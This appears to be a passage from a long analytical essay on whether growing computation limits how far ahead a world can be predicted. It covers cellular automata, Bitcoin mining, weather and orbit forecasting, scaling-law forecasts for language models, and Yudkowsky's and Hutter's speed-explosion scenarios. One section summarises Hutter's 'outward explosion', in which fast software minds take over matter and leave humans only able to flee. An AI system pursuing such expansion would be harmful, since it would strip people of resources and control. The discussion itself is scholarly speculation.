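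A better example is an automaton with 14 colours, designed by Albert and Culik, that can imitate any other automaton. Its designers left part of its rule undefined. When Israeli and Goldenfeld completed it by letting cells keep their colour, they found a coarse version with four states that tracks three kinds of lasting structure and leaves out anything more complicated. A forecaster could use the coarse version to predict where those structures will be in a million steps, but not what the automaton will have computed.

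Other authors have extended the finding to society. *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) concludes that a predictive theory may depend on finding the right level of description. *Prediction* (2010) compares the problem to forecasting the air in an office, where each of roughly 10²⁵ molecules becomes unpredictable after a few collisions but the temperature is easy to forecast. Both works describe rule 110 as becoming simple and predictable, which is true only of its trivial versions. The argument about large blocks also doesn't carry over to economies, because they don't follow one short rule everywhere.

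The office air does count against a variant of Soto's argument that relies on granularity, which holds that a microchip is hard to predict because it turns electricity into heat through many tiny changes of state, whereas a rock is uniform and uses no power. The air also goes through many tiny changes. The chip is different because some of its changes affect things people care about.

### Bitcoin mining

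Bitcoin mining uses an enormous amount of computation to produce a steady result. Miners compete to add the next block of transactions to the currency's shared ledger. To win, a miner has to find a number that gives a result below a target when a fixed procedure called a hash function scrambles it together with the block's contents. Cryptographers designed the function so that the only known way to find such a number is to keep guessing. In late 2025 the network made about 10²¹ guesses a second. Each guess takes very roughly 100,000 bit operations, so the total is about 10²⁶ a second, or 0.02 oklo. That is more than ten times the rate for the AI chips of mid-2026. Laughlin's estimate of 0.001 oklo for the world's computers in *the singularity* can't have included Bitcoin mining.

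Yet anyone can predict roughly how many blocks the miners will add tomorrow. The average is 144, one every ten minutes, with a standard deviation of about 12. A thousandfold increase in mining power would change this only briefly, because the software adjusts the target after every 2,016 blocks, by up to a factor of four each time. Blocks would arrive a thousand times too fast at first, but five adjustments would bring the average interval back to ten minutes in less than five days.

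The details remain as unpredictable as Soto's GPUs. To know the next winning number in advance, an observer would have to do about as much guessing as the miners. If a casino paid out according to whether that number was odd or even, a bit that didn't matter before would decide who won money. The same machines can therefore be easy or hard to predict, depending on which outcomes people tie to their output.

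This is a reason not to use the density of computation as a measure of unpredictability, since miners have greatly increased it without making the world noticeably harder to forecast. The problem affects X less, because Soto counts only thinking and mining isn't thinking. But thinking can be repetitive too. If a million copies of an AI model receive the same question and run without any randomness, they all give the same answer, and an observer who runs one copy knows what the others will do. A better formula would divide X by the rate of operations that affect the outcome in question and don't duplicate one another. There is no established way to measure that rate, and it could grow much more slowly than the number of chips.

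### Ten times the computation

Even if the observer's compute grows as fast as the world's, Soto isn't certain that the horizon stays at X operations. Suppose an observer needs A FLOP to predict X FLOP of the world's thinking, and then both the observer's and the world's compute grow tenfold. The observer could predict 10X FLOP with 10A if they could divide the world into ten parts and spend A on each. The horizon would then grow tenfold in operations and wouldn't shrink in clock time.

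However, the parts may affect one another. Ten parts form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. Soto points out that the observer's own computers would also gain from being connected, but the gain might be smaller than the added difficulty. Judging by past experience, he thinks this is probably not a problem, though he doesn't say which experience he means.

Many problems do get harder faster than they get bigger. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay on gwern.net, examines an argument by the writer Ramez Naam that AI can't improve itself explosively because designing better minds is a problem of this kind. Applied to prediction, the simplest version is a power law,

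A = cXᵖ,

where c and p describe how hard the world is to predict. If p is 2, predicting 10X takes 100A, and an observer with only 10A gets to about 3.2X.

This might seem to refute the idea of a constant horizon, but it can also explain it. A forecast has to be ready before the events happen. Suppose that the observer performs a share s of the world's operations and can think for only as long as the horizon lasts. While the world performs X operations, the observer performs sX. Setting sX equal to cXᵖ gives

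X = (s/c)^(1/(p − 1))

when p is greater than 1. The world's rate has dropped out. However fast the computers become, X stays the same as long as s, c and p do. Steeply rising costs prevent the observer from seeing further in operations, but they don't bring the horizon any closer.

If p is exactly 1, the result depends on whether s is larger than c. Fully simulating an irreducible process roughly fits this case, with c near 1, because predicting X operations takes about X operations. An observer with a small share of the world's computation could never keep up. Any useful horizon must therefore come from shortcuts, such as the coarse rule for traffic jams.

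The main threat to a constant horizon is an increase in c, which would mean that the same number of operations had become harder to predict. A 10% increase in c reduces X by 9% if p is 2, but by a factor of 2.6 if p is 1.1. Soto's concern about connections can be restated as a reason c might rise. Ten times as many minds, each thinking at the same speed, perform X operations in a tenth of the time, but about a hundred times as many pairs of minds could interact. If the original minds all ran ten times faster instead, there would be no new pairs and no obvious reason for c to rise.

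Soto also worries that people's rules of thumb, developed in a world with little machine thinking, may fail in one full of it. An observer could develop new ones, but he compares the effort to growing up again. This kind of search grows quickly for cellular automata, where there are 65,534 non-trivial ways to reduce a block of four black or white cells to a single cell, and more than four billion for a block of five. Researchers have since looked for better methods, as in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata* (2020). After a single change in how the world works, the observer would have to relearn the rules only once, but if the world kept changing in kind before the observer had finished learning, the rules would always be out of date.

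*Complexity no Bar to AI* gives two reasons to be less pessimistic. Proofs that a problem is hard usually concern exact answers in the worst case, while approximate answers can take far less computation. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities is a hard problem, but by 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible. The essay also quotes Freeman Dyson's paraphrase of John von Neumann, whose plan was to predict stable processes and control unstable ones. Bitcoin's software similarly keeps blocks ten minutes apart by correcting the target, without forecasting how many miners will join. Someone who wants to steer events can replace some prediction with such control, if the corrections come quickly enough.

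### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers could measure c and p in simulated economies of AI agents, where they know exactly how many operations the agents perform. They would choose the questions in advance, such as the price of a good or which of two coalitions will win a vote, and fix the accuracy that counts as success. They would then find the least computation that any forecasting method needs to reach that accuracy, and repeat the measurement as the agents perform more operations. The slope of a plot of this computation against the agents' operations, with both axes logarithmic, is p.

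One could test whether connections between agents raise c by comparing a run in which ten agents perform a total of X operations with one in which a thousand agents perform the same total. If both runs were equally difficult to forecast, Soto's horizon would still hold as the number of minds grew. If the thousand agents were harder to predict, rerunning them without communication would show how much of the added difficulty came from their interactions.

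The researchers would also need to compare forecasting methods trained on small populations with methods trained from scratch on large ones. If only the methods trained on small populations did badly, the problem would be outdated rules of thumb, and the computation used for retraining would indicate how much it takes to replace them. Even a clear result would have to be extrapolated from thousands of simulated agents to a world of eight billion people and far more machines.

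## How much prediction a given amount of computation buys

Nobody has run that experiment on simulated economies, but three other fields have evidence on how forecasts improve with effort. Meteorologists score their forecasts every day. Astronomers can calculate how fast errors in planetary orbits grow. AI developers use the performance of smaller language models to predict how well a large one will perform, and they already measure the gap in size between them in training compute.

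### Why errors grow exponentially

Suppose that a forecaster's picture of the atmosphere is slightly wrong. The real atmosphere and the forecaster's version both change over the next hour, and the difference between those changes is roughly proportional to the error. The error therefore grows by about the same percentage each day while it is small. If it starts at e₀ and doubles every D days, then after t days it is

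e(t) = e₀ × 2^(t/D).

The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches some tolerance E, which takes

H = D log₂(E/e₀)

days. Making e₀ ten times smaller adds D log₂ 10, or about 3.3D, however good the forecast was before.

For example, a temperature forecast might start with an error of half a degree that doubles every two days, and become useless when the error reaches eight degrees. That takes four doublings, so the forecast lasts eight days. Measurements ten times as accurate would make it last 14.6 days, and measurements a hundred times as accurate would make it last 21.3 days, which is less than three times as long as the original forecast.

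*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) shows the same effect with a simple rule that starts with 0.5, then repeatedly squares the result and subtracts 1.9. If the starting value is off by 10⁻¹⁰, the forecast stays within 50% of the true value for 49 steps. Making the starting value a million times more accurate extends this to 74 steps. Improving the accuracy by more than 25 orders of magnitude makes the forecast last only about three times as long.

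The paper concludes that superintelligent machines might be only slightly better than people at predicting and planning. Its arithmetic is right, but this conclusion is too broad. Many useful forecasts don't need the exact state. As the paper notes, anyone can predict with certainty that this number will stay between −2 and 2. A planner can also adjust as events unfold. Even a small advantage in prediction can be valuable, and the paper gives the example of a machine that could dominate the stock market by predicting five seconds further ahead than its rivals.

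### A day of weather per decade

Weather forecasts have improved slowly compared with the computers that produce them. *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) reports that forecasts gained about one day of range per decade, so a six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005. Over the same period, computing power grew about tenfold every five years. Each tenfold increase in computing power therefore came with about half a day of extra range.

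That is far less than the 6.6 days in the temperature example, because ten times the computing doesn't make the starting measurements ten times as accurate. It allows a forecaster's grid only a little more than twice as fine, since halving the distance between grid points quadruples the number of columns of air to calculate and usually means halving the time step too, so the work grows eightfold.

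Computing also doesn't account for all of the half-day gain. Satellites and better methods arrived during the same decades, and Bauer and colleagues say the contributions are hard to separate because each improvement helps the others. They describe a forecast for Europe in February 2014 that was badly wrong after six days. Researchers traced much of the error to the tropical East Pacific, where there were few wind measurements, a gap that a faster computer wouldn't have filled. When they reran the forecast with that region held close to what had happened, the error over Europe fell by about half.

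Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, estimate that ten times the computing power reduces the error in three-day temperature forecasts by a third of a degree. In chess, a tenfold increase was associated with a gain of 242 points on the Elo rating scale, about half the difference between a master and a grandmaster. Chess programs look ahead through possible moves, and if each player has ten options per turn, looking four turns ahead means checking 10,000 positions, while looking six ahead means checking a million. Across the five fields they studied, computing power accounted for between 49% and 94% of the variation in performance. These correlations may include some benefit from better software that arrived with the faster machines.

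In 2015, Bauer and colleagues expected future weather systems to need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation and about ten times as much electricity. At the historical rate, that increase in computation would extend forecasts by one to one and a half days.

### Whether two weeks is the limit

If errors always doubled at the same rate, better measurements could extend a forecast indefinitely. The familiar two-week limit goes back to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early atmospheric model doubled every five days. At that rate, errors double only 2.8 times in two weeks, and measurements ten times as accurate would extend the forecast by another 17 days.

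In 1969, Edward Lorenz gave a reason for a firmer limit on weather forecasting. Errors in small features, such as individual clouds, grow faster than errors in large ones and then spread to larger scales. Suppose, for illustration, that an error takes five days to spread from storms to whole continents and two and a half days to reach storms from the next scale down, with the time halving again at each smaller scale. The total, 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 and so on, never exceeds ten days, so even the finest measurements could not extend the forecast past day ten.

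Actual estimates of the limit on weather forecasts are somewhat longer. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) cites a 2019 study which found that reducing errors in the starting conditions to a tenth of today's would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. The limit also depends on what is being forecast. Bauer and colleagues put it at hours to days for small-scale events, one to two weeks for dangerous weather, about a month for large-scale patterns and about a season for anomalies in the global circulation.

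Vonich and Hakim challenged the two-week limit with GraphCast, an AI model that forecasts global weather in six-hour steps. They started it from the recorded state of the atmosphere, compared the forecast with what had happened, and calculated which small changes to the starting state would have reduced the error. They made those changes and repeated the process over longer and longer periods. For 732 starting times in 2020, this reduced the ten-day error by an average of 86%, and by at least 77% in every case. They extended the process to 32 days for 61 of those times, and the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days by a common standard.

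These were hindcasts, because the method finds starting states using the weather of the following weeks, which a forecaster working in real time couldn't know. Each case took only about four hours on a single Nvidia A100 chip, so computing power wasn't the obstacle to real-time use.

The experiment also shows how precision limits the horizon. Vonich and Hakim had to switch from 32-bit to 64-bit arithmetic for periods beyond 14 days, because the necessary changes to the starting state became too small for 32-bit numbers to represent. A 32-bit number has 24 significant bits and a 64-bit number has 53. When they ran GraphCast from two nearly identical states, the difference doubled about once a day, so the extra 29 bits extend the horizon by at most about 29 days.

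A starting state that reproduces the next month's weather may not be the true one. In a chaotic model, tiny changes to the starting state have large effects weeks later, so a method that adjusts it using the weather later observed can find changes that cancel the model's own mistakes. Vonich and Hakim tested for this by giving the improved starting states to a different AI model, Pangu-Weather. That model's error on the fourth day fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast, so some of the improvement was real, but much of it was specific to GraphCast.

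Vonich and Hakim's follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), supports that reading. They left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast's internal parameters, which improved the forecasts by about as much. A better fit therefore can't show whether the starting state or the model was wrong. They then adjusted both, but kept a change to the starting state only if it also helped Pangu-Weather. The gap between the two models' average improvement fell from 64% to 10%.

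Researchers also dispute whether these models can test Lorenz's limit at all. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found that small errors do not grow rapidly in AI weather models, and traced this to training data that leave out small, fast processes. In versions of Pangu-Weather with shorter time steps, errors grew more like those in a physics-based model, and the useful forecast shrank from 9.3 days with a 24-hour step to 2.0 days with a one-hour step.

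The same trade-off appears in a simple mathematical system with eight slow variables and 256 fast ones. An AI model given only the slow variables predicted them about seven times as accurately as one given all the variables. Israeli and Goldenfeld's coarse versions of cellular automata were similarly easier to forecast because they left out detail.

Vonich and Hakim reply that they checked their forecasts against real weather, not another simulation. They suggest that small errors may have only a weak effect on large-scale weather. This is possible, but their result doesn't show it, because they used the real weather to choose the starting states. Forecasts that stayed accurate for a month without that information would be much stronger evidence.

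A long run does not by itself show that an AI model can forecast. *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?* (Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) ran nine models for two simulated years, and four of them never produced runaway values. But one of those four, Aurora, took its seasons from the date rather than from the state of the atmosphere. When given a January atmosphere labelled with a June date, it switched to June weather within days.

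Better methods can also greatly reduce the resources a forecast needs. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an old estimate that forecasting the weather from past data would take 10³⁰ years of records. Current AI models use about 40 years. The estimate assumed that a forecaster would search the records for a day closely resembling today, whereas neural networks learn general patterns in how the weather changes. An estimate of how much computation is needed to predict society could likewise be too high because it assumes an inefficient method.

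### Planetary orbits

Planetary orbits are chaotic too, but errors in predicting them grow far more slowly. In work that began in 1989, the astronomer Jacques Laskar calculated that an error in the Earth's position grows about tenfold every ten million years. An error of 15 metres today becomes 150 million kilometres after 100 million years. That is the distance from the Earth to the Sun, so the forecast is no longer any use for locating the Earth in its orbit.

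Measuring the position 10,000 times as accurately, to within 1.5 millimetres, would add 40 million years to the forecast. Even with an error as small as the Planck length, 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres, the forecast would reach only about 460 million years, while the Sun should last about another five billion.

As a forecast gets longer, the computation it needs grows much more slowly than the accuracy it needs in the starting measurement. To extend the forecast from 100 to 200 million years, an astronomer has to calculate twice as many steps and carry about twice as many digits. With schoolbook multiplication and a numerical method that makes good use of the extra digits, this takes about eight times as much computation. But the starting measurement has to be ten billion times as accurate, with an error of 1.5 nanometres instead of 15 metres.

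This difference matters for Soto's horizon. Weather and orbits are hard to predict mainly because nobody can measure them exactly, but an observer with access to a computer can copy its memory exactly. If the program uses no randomness and receives no outside input, chaos doesn't limit how far ahead the observer can predict. The observer only needs enough operations to run the program, or a shortcut to its result. Predictions about a society of people and machines are limited by both measurement error and computation, because the machines respond to people and events that nobody can measure exactly.

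### Predicting language models from smaller ones

Developers usually predict a language model's *loss*, a measure of how badly it guesses the next piece of a text. Loss tends to fall along a smooth curve as training compute C increases:

L(C) = aC^b + c,

where b is negative and c is a floor that more compute can't get below. In 2023, OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss accurately from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It made the prediction shortly after the training run began.

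Test scores are harder to predict than loss. In 2024, David Owen, a researcher at Epoch AI, used smaller models to predict the scores of models with ten times as much training compute. His predictions were typically off by about 6 percentage points for an average over many tasks and about 18 for individual tasks.

Average scores are easier to predict than scores on individual tasks, partly because errors on different tasks cancel out. Individual scores can also jump even when the underlying skill improves steadily. If a task requires 20 correct steps in a row, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the task about 1% of the time. At 90% per step it succeeds 12% of the time, and at 95% it succeeds 36% of the time. Someone who had seen only the first result might conclude that the task was too hard for models.

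### The same forecasts by date and by compute

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, predicted the best score on six benchmarks in two ways, from release date and from training compute. They sorted 38 models into four groups by release date, then used the first group to predict the second, the first two to predict the third, and the first three to predict the fourth.

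Some methods predicted the score directly from the date or the compute. Others first predicted a general measure of ability and then converted it into a score. That measure was either an Elo rating based on people's preferences between pairs of answers or a single number summarising a model's results on several benchmarks.

| Method | Typical error using compute, percentage points | Typical error using date, percentage points |
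|---|---|---|
| Straight to the score | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through people's ratings | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the benchmark summary | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Compute was a slightly better predictor than dates with the direct method, and dates were better with the other two. This may be because dates also reflect progress in algorithms. Pimpale and colleagues adjusted their compute figures for how efficiently developers had divided compute between model size and training data, but left out general improvements in software, post-training, and the computation a model uses to answer. Effective compute might have predicted better, but they didn't test it.

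Compute predicted scores clearly better than release dates did when the test included all the models, not just the best ones. The typical error was 10.2 points with compute and 14.6 with dates. Developers release small models alongside large ones, so a release date is a poor guide to a particular model's capability.

The evidence is too limited to show whether computation or calendar time works better as a unit over several years, because there are few leading models and some of the test periods lasted only two months. No study seems to have measured, in both units, how the error grows as forecasts reach further ahead.

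More data of the same kind might not show whether compute or calendar time is the better unit for forecasts, either. If the compute in the largest training runs grows fivefold every year, a tenfold increase always takes 1.4 years, so a forecast that is reliable for one order of magnitude is also reliable for 1.4 years. The two units give different forecasts only when growth speeds up or slows down, or when a model departs from the trend, as GPT-5 did by using less training compute than GPT-4.5. A slowdown like the one Whitfill and colleagues describe would be a good test. If progress depends on compute, forecasts by date would predict new capabilities too early, and forecasts by compute should be more accurate.

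Pimpale and colleagues based their own forecasts on dates because companies no longer disclose the training compute of most leading models. They predicted that in January 2026 the best AI agents would solve 87% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair. They warned that this might be too low because the forecast didn't account for models that spend more computation on each answer. It was slightly too high, as the best published score at the time was about 81%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

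### How to score a horizon in operations

The three fields measure different things, so their results don't convert directly into one another.

| Field | Unit of distance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | Days | Half a day more for ten times the computing, together with better data and methods |
| The Earth's orbit | Years | Ten million years more for ten times the precision |
| Language models | Training compute | Average scores predicted to within about 6 points over a tenfold increase |

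In the first two fields, the forecaster uses computation, but the distance to the outcome is still measured in time. For language models, the distance is measured by the computation used to build the model being predicted. Soto's horizon involves both kinds of computation, so a test would have to record how much the forecaster used and how much the world performed before the outcome.

The test would also need a fixed question, a set margin of error and a simple baseline to beat. Meteorologists count a forecast as skilful only if it does better than a baseline such as the average for the time of year. For AI, the baseline could be a trend line based on dates. The horizon would be the greatest distance ahead at which forecasts still beat the trend line and, say, nine in ten fall within the margin of error.

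That distance could be measured as a ratio or as a number of operations. Going from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP takes 9 × 10²⁶ more operations, while going from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ takes ten times as many. If a forecaster can always see one order of magnitude ahead, the number of operations they can see ahead therefore grows, even though the ratio stays constant. Soto's X is a number of operations, so the evidence from language models doesn't directly test whether X stays the same.

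A prediction can also span a large increase in compute but little calendar time. OpenAI's prediction for GPT-4 covered four orders of magnitude of compute, an increase that would take almost six years at fivefold annual growth. But OpenAI had already started the training run, so it could check the prediction as soon as the run finished. The prediction showed that loss follows a regular curve across models of different sizes, but it didn't show that anyone could foresee the state of AI six years later.

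The choice of score can make the same progress look large or small. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* tested a chess program on 100 positions and found that, beyond a certain point, doubling the search changed the chosen move only about 5% of the time. Progress can look larger when measured by game results, because a slightly better choice in a few positions can decide a game. Thompson and colleagues associate ten times the computing with a gain of 242 Elo points, which would give a player about 80% of the points against its weaker version.

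### From a score to its consequences

A perfect forecast of a model's loss wouldn't be enough to predict what people will do with the model, because its usefulness depends partly on the software around it. Pimpale and colleagues got Claude 3.5 Sonnet to solve about 33% of the SWE-bench problems with a simple set of tools, while the best public system known to use the same model solved 62.2%. That 29-point difference is larger than the typical error of any method in their comparison, and it came from work other people did after the model's release.

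We can't predict the size of a model's effects on society from the smooth curve for loss, because those effects also depend on whether businesses reorganise around the model, what it costs to run and how governments respond. People's reactions to a forecast can also change the outcome. If forecasters credibly predict that AI will soon be able to carry out serious cyberattacks, companies may strengthen their defences and make the attacks less likely to succeed.

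Forecasters could test whether computation is the better unit for such questions by predicting the same social outcome in two ways. One group might predict the share of companies using AI agents in January 2029, and another might predict the share when the largest training run reaches 10²⁸ FLOP. Judges could settle the first forecast with a survey, but for the second they would also need AI developers to disclose when a run reached that size.

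## Whether the threshold looks the same to slow and fast observers

Human forecasters think at about the same speed from one decade to the next. If minds can run on computers, some may think fast enough to experience a thousand years in one calendar year. They would agree with people about how many operations the world's computers had performed, but not about how quickly a threshold had been reached.

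### Yudkowsky's series on two clocks

In 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked what would happen if computing speeds doubled every two years and AI systems took over the research. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, quotes his answer. Each doubling takes two years of work. AI researchers that start out as fast as humans need two calendar years for the first doubling. They then think twice as fast, so the next two years of work take one calendar year, the next two take six months, and so on. After n doublings, the calendar shows

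2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4(1 − 2⁻ⁿ) years,

while the researchers have lived through 2n years.

| Doublings | Speed compared with a human | Calendar years | Researchers' own years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.875 | 10 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 3.996 | 20 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 3.999996 | 40 |

In calendar time, speed becomes infinite after four years, which is a mathematical singularity. By the researchers' own clock, every doubling takes two years and the doublings never end, so they never reach a date when speed becomes infinite.

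Counting operations gives the same result as the researchers' clock. By Davidson's estimate for the brain, one year of human thought takes about 3.2 × 10²² FLOP, however fast the computer runs it. Each doubling therefore takes 6.3 × 10²² FLOP per researcher, and speed remains finite after any finite number of operations.

Yudkowsky's later post *Sustained Strong Recursion* gives a continuous version in which the whole population runs on the chips that its own factories make. If y is the time people have experienced and t is calendar time, then with suitable units

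dy/dt = eʸ, so y = −ln(C − t),

which becomes infinite when t reaches C. The post also points out that history can't show which clock chip progress follows. Moore's law, the steady exponential improvement of computer chips, might depend on how often the planets go round the Sun or on how long engineers spend thinking. Because human brains have always run at the same speed, both versions fit the record equally well. Yudkowsky prefers the second because thinking plausibly causes better chips and planetary orbits don't.

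A delay also has a different length on each clock. If chip progress stalled for ten years of the population's own time while everyone was running 64 times as fast as a human, people outside would see a pause of 57 days.

Yudkowsky didn't consider the scenario realistic. It assumes that robots and sensors speed up along with the researchers, and it leaves out the possibility of making researchers more numerous or more intelligent. Known physics also rules out infinite computation in a finite time. In a letter to a magazine in 2000, which Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: What is the singularity?*, reposted to a mailing list, he described the idea of growth going to infinity as half-serious speculation. He thought the word "singularity" should refer to the rise of greater-than-human intelligence and the failure of prediction that follows. (Whether each round of improvement could really keep getting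 shorter is a separate matter.)

### What Hutter's outsiders see

Computer scientist Marcus Hutter distinguishes *insiders*, software minds that speed up, from *outsiders*, biological humans who don't. In his scenario, insiders design better computers and machines build them. Outsiders contribute less and less because they think too slowly, and eventually can only watch.

What outside observers see depends on how computing grows. In an *inward explosion*, a fixed amount of matter becomes an increasingly efficient computer, until it is the best one that matter can form. For a while, outsiders can record events inside and study them in slow motion, but they fall further behind. If the inside runs a thousand times as fast as they do, an hour of recording takes them about six weeks to watch. Later, their equipment can't record events quickly enough, and they can measure only coarse properties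 such as heat.

Insiders could slow down to talk to outsiders, but a human brain can absorb only a limited amount of information. Adding computers to the brain would help, though once the computers did most of the thinking, the person would effectively be an insider.

Hutter also argues that an advanced virtual society might look like noise, because its members would have good reasons to compress their data, and perfectly compressed data are indistinguishable from random numbers. This argument isn't conclusive, since a compressed film also looks random, but anyone with the right software can watch it. Outsiders could also judge insiders by results, just as a beginner who doesn't understand a chess program's moves can see that it wins.

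In an *outward explosion*, computers take over more and more matter without becoming more efficient. Outsiders then have to compete for resources with minds more capable than their own. Hutter thinks outsiders could probably only flee, and not for long, because the expansion might approach the speed of light.

Thresholds in computation per gram don't distinguish between more chips and faster chips. Laughlin divides by the mass of the whole planet, so the Earth could go from 0.001 to 1 oklo with a thousand times as many chips or with the same mass of chips running a thousand times as fast. Outsiders might be in danger in only one of these cases.

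Power would be a far greater strain than matter, though. With H100 servers, 1 oklo would take 21 terawatts of power and about 500 million tonnes of equipment, which is less than a ten-trillionth of the Earth's mass. Outsiders would probably notice the competition in their electricity supply first.

In 2012, Hutter described the growth of computing as both inward and outward. At the current doubling times for AI chips, better efficiency accounts for about three-eighths of the doublings and higher power consumption for the other five-eighths.

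### What insiders experience

Hutter argues that if faster computers sped up a whole virtual world, including its inhabitants, nobody inside could tell. A virtual pendulum would still swing the same number of times during a conversation. If the inhabitants had a window to the outside, they would see the outside world slow down. *Sustained Strong Recursion* describes the same effect in a population that suddenly receives chips from six doublings ahead. Outsiders measure growth 64 times as fast, while citizens see only that the planets have slowed down in the sky.

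The same reasoning applies to any threshold that includes a rate. The oklo is a number of operations per gram per ordinary second. A mind running a thousand times as fast as a human experiences a thousand seconds in each ordinary one, so by its clock a planet at 1 oklo is only at 0.001 oklo, the density Earth had reached in mid-2026. If all the insiders sped up as much as the computers, the density by their clock would never rise. They could still use a physical clock to measure ordinary seconds and agree with outsiders about the density, but nothing about their lives would change when it reached 1 oklo.

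A perfectly uniform speed-up would be hard to arrange, because the speed of light is fixed. A signal needs at least 0.07 seconds to travel halfway round the Earth, and a mind running a million times as fast as a human would experience that as more than eighteen hours. As insiders on different continents sped up, their distant friends would seem to take longer and longer to reply, unless the computers running them were also moved closer together.

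Extra computing power could instead support more inhabitants. No individual would then speed up, and Hutter thinks limited computing power would also limit each one's intelligence. The society would produce more inventions per year and might become more intelligent as a whole, as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant. He doubts its intelligence would grow without limit, since larger groups don't clearly make better decisions.

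If computing power didn't grow, insiders would still have new inventions and fashions, but Hutter considers an intelligence explosion implausible in that case, even with better algorithms. Davidson and Houlden later put the probability of a software-only speed-up at 60%, which makes Hutter's judgement look too confident, though three years of progress in one year might not be an explosion in his sense.

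### Speed and intelligence

Hutter distinguishes speed from intelligence by considering an agent and its environment. If both speed up equally, only an outside clock would show any difference. If only the environment speeds up, the agent has more information for each decision but less time to think about it. For example, a person whose colleagues reply very slowly would get more done if those colleagues started answering at once. If only the agent speeds up, it has more time to think between observations but less new information to think about. Speeding up either one alone could improve decisions up to a point.

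Humans are more intelligent than dogs but not faster, so speeding up a dog wouldn't produce a human. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about chimpanzees. Their brains are about a quarter the size of ours, but a chimpanzee can't do in four years what a human does in one.

An intelligence singularity can also depend on the scale used to measure intelligence. In one of Hutter's examples, the best possible chess player has an intelligence of 1, and the best available program has an intelligence of t at time t. The program approaches 1 steadily, without a singularity. If intelligence is measured as 1/(1 − t) instead, it becomes infinite at t = 1, and an increase from 0.999 to 0.9999 on the original scale becomes an increase from 1,000 to 10,000. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, but he allows that a tiny advantage might decide which agents survive.

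He concludes that a virtual world with hyperbolically growing computing power would inevitably have a speed explosion in physical time, but that perhaps nobody would perceive an intelligence explosion. Insiders who sped up with their surroundings would experience progress at a normal pace. Outsiders would see minds getting faster, and possibly more intelligent, until they could no longer follow what was happening.

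This conclusion depends on where the extra computing power goes. If it went to the minds themselves and not to their surroundings, Hutter expects that competition would make them more intelligent. They could then notice the change by comparing themselves with slower minds or with records of their own past. Outsiders might also follow more than he expects if humans are already close to the upper limit of intelligence, because they would then only need to slow the recordings down. He doubts that humans are that close but doesn't rule it out.

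### The observer's share

Observers inside a world may notice nothing if it only gets faster. Soto's reason for worry also applies to worlds that get larger. It concerns the *observer's share*, which is the observer's computation divided by all the computation in the world they are trying to predict.

In mid-2026, one person's share of the computation done by human brains and AI chips together was about 1 in 8 billion. For a person who could foresee the next two months, the horizon X was about 4.3 × 10³¹ FLOP.

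If the world's computation grows a thousandfold, it performs X operations in 88 minutes instead of 61 days. An unaccelerated human then has only 88 minutes to think about them, while an upload (a software copy of a human mind) running ten times as fast as the original has about 15 hours of its own time.

The effect on the prediction horizon depends on how quickly prediction gets harder. The table uses the earlier power law, in which predicting X operations takes computation proportional to Xᵖ, and assumes that the world stays equally hard to predict in every other way.

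| Observer | Share | Own thinking time per X operations | Calendar horizon if p = 2 | Calendar horizon if p = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human in mid-2026 | 1 in 8 billion | 61 days | 61 days | 61 days |
| Human after the growth | 1 in 8 trillion | 88 minutes | 5 seconds | 3 minutes |
| Upload at 10 times human speed | 1 in 800 billion | 15 hours | 53 seconds | 9 minutes |
| Upload at 1,000 times human speed | 1 in 8 billion | 61 days | 88 minutes | 88 minutes |

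With p = 2, the human's smaller share cuts their horizon a thousandfold in operations. The world also performs those operations a thousand times as fast, which shortens the horizon further in calendar time. The faster upload keeps its share, so it can foresee as many operations as before, and the 88 minutes seem like 61 days to it.

The slower upload shows how Hutter's and Soto's concerns differ. If the thousandfold growth came from a hundred times as many minds, each running ten times as fast, this upload would keep pace with everyone it met and feel no change in speed, but its share would still have fallen a hundredfold. Soto expects something like this, because a civilisation that can speed up minds can also build many more of them.

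An observer can keep a constant share by copying itself or by using more computers. After the thousandfold growth, a person who controlled the largest data centre of June 2025 would still have about 300 times the share that an unaided human has now. But that person would have to read its forecasts at human speed.

Some evidence suggests that a person's share of human thinking matters less than the formula implies. The world's population doubled between the mid-1970s and the early 2020s, which halved each person's share. With p = 2, that should have halved how far ahead people could foresee, measured in operations, yet over the same period weather forecasts extended several days further ahead. Forecasters share their results, so the computation available to institutions may matter more than the computation in one person's head.

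### Moving clocks

Relativity adds another difference between observers, but a very small one in practice. All observers agree on how many operations a computer performs between switching on and printing its answer, but they may disagree about how long this took. A computer flying past at 87% of the speed of light performs half as many operations per second by a stationary observer's clock as by a clock on board. Gravity has a similar effect, but clocks on the Earth's surface lose only about 22 milliseconds a year compared with clocks far from any large mass.

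A worldwide total is slightly harder to define, because observers in relative motion can disagree about whether events in different places are simultaneous, and so about whether computers in those places have reached a combined total yet. For computers on opposite sides of the Earth and an observer moving at 30 kilometres per second relative to them, the disagreement is about four millionths of a second.

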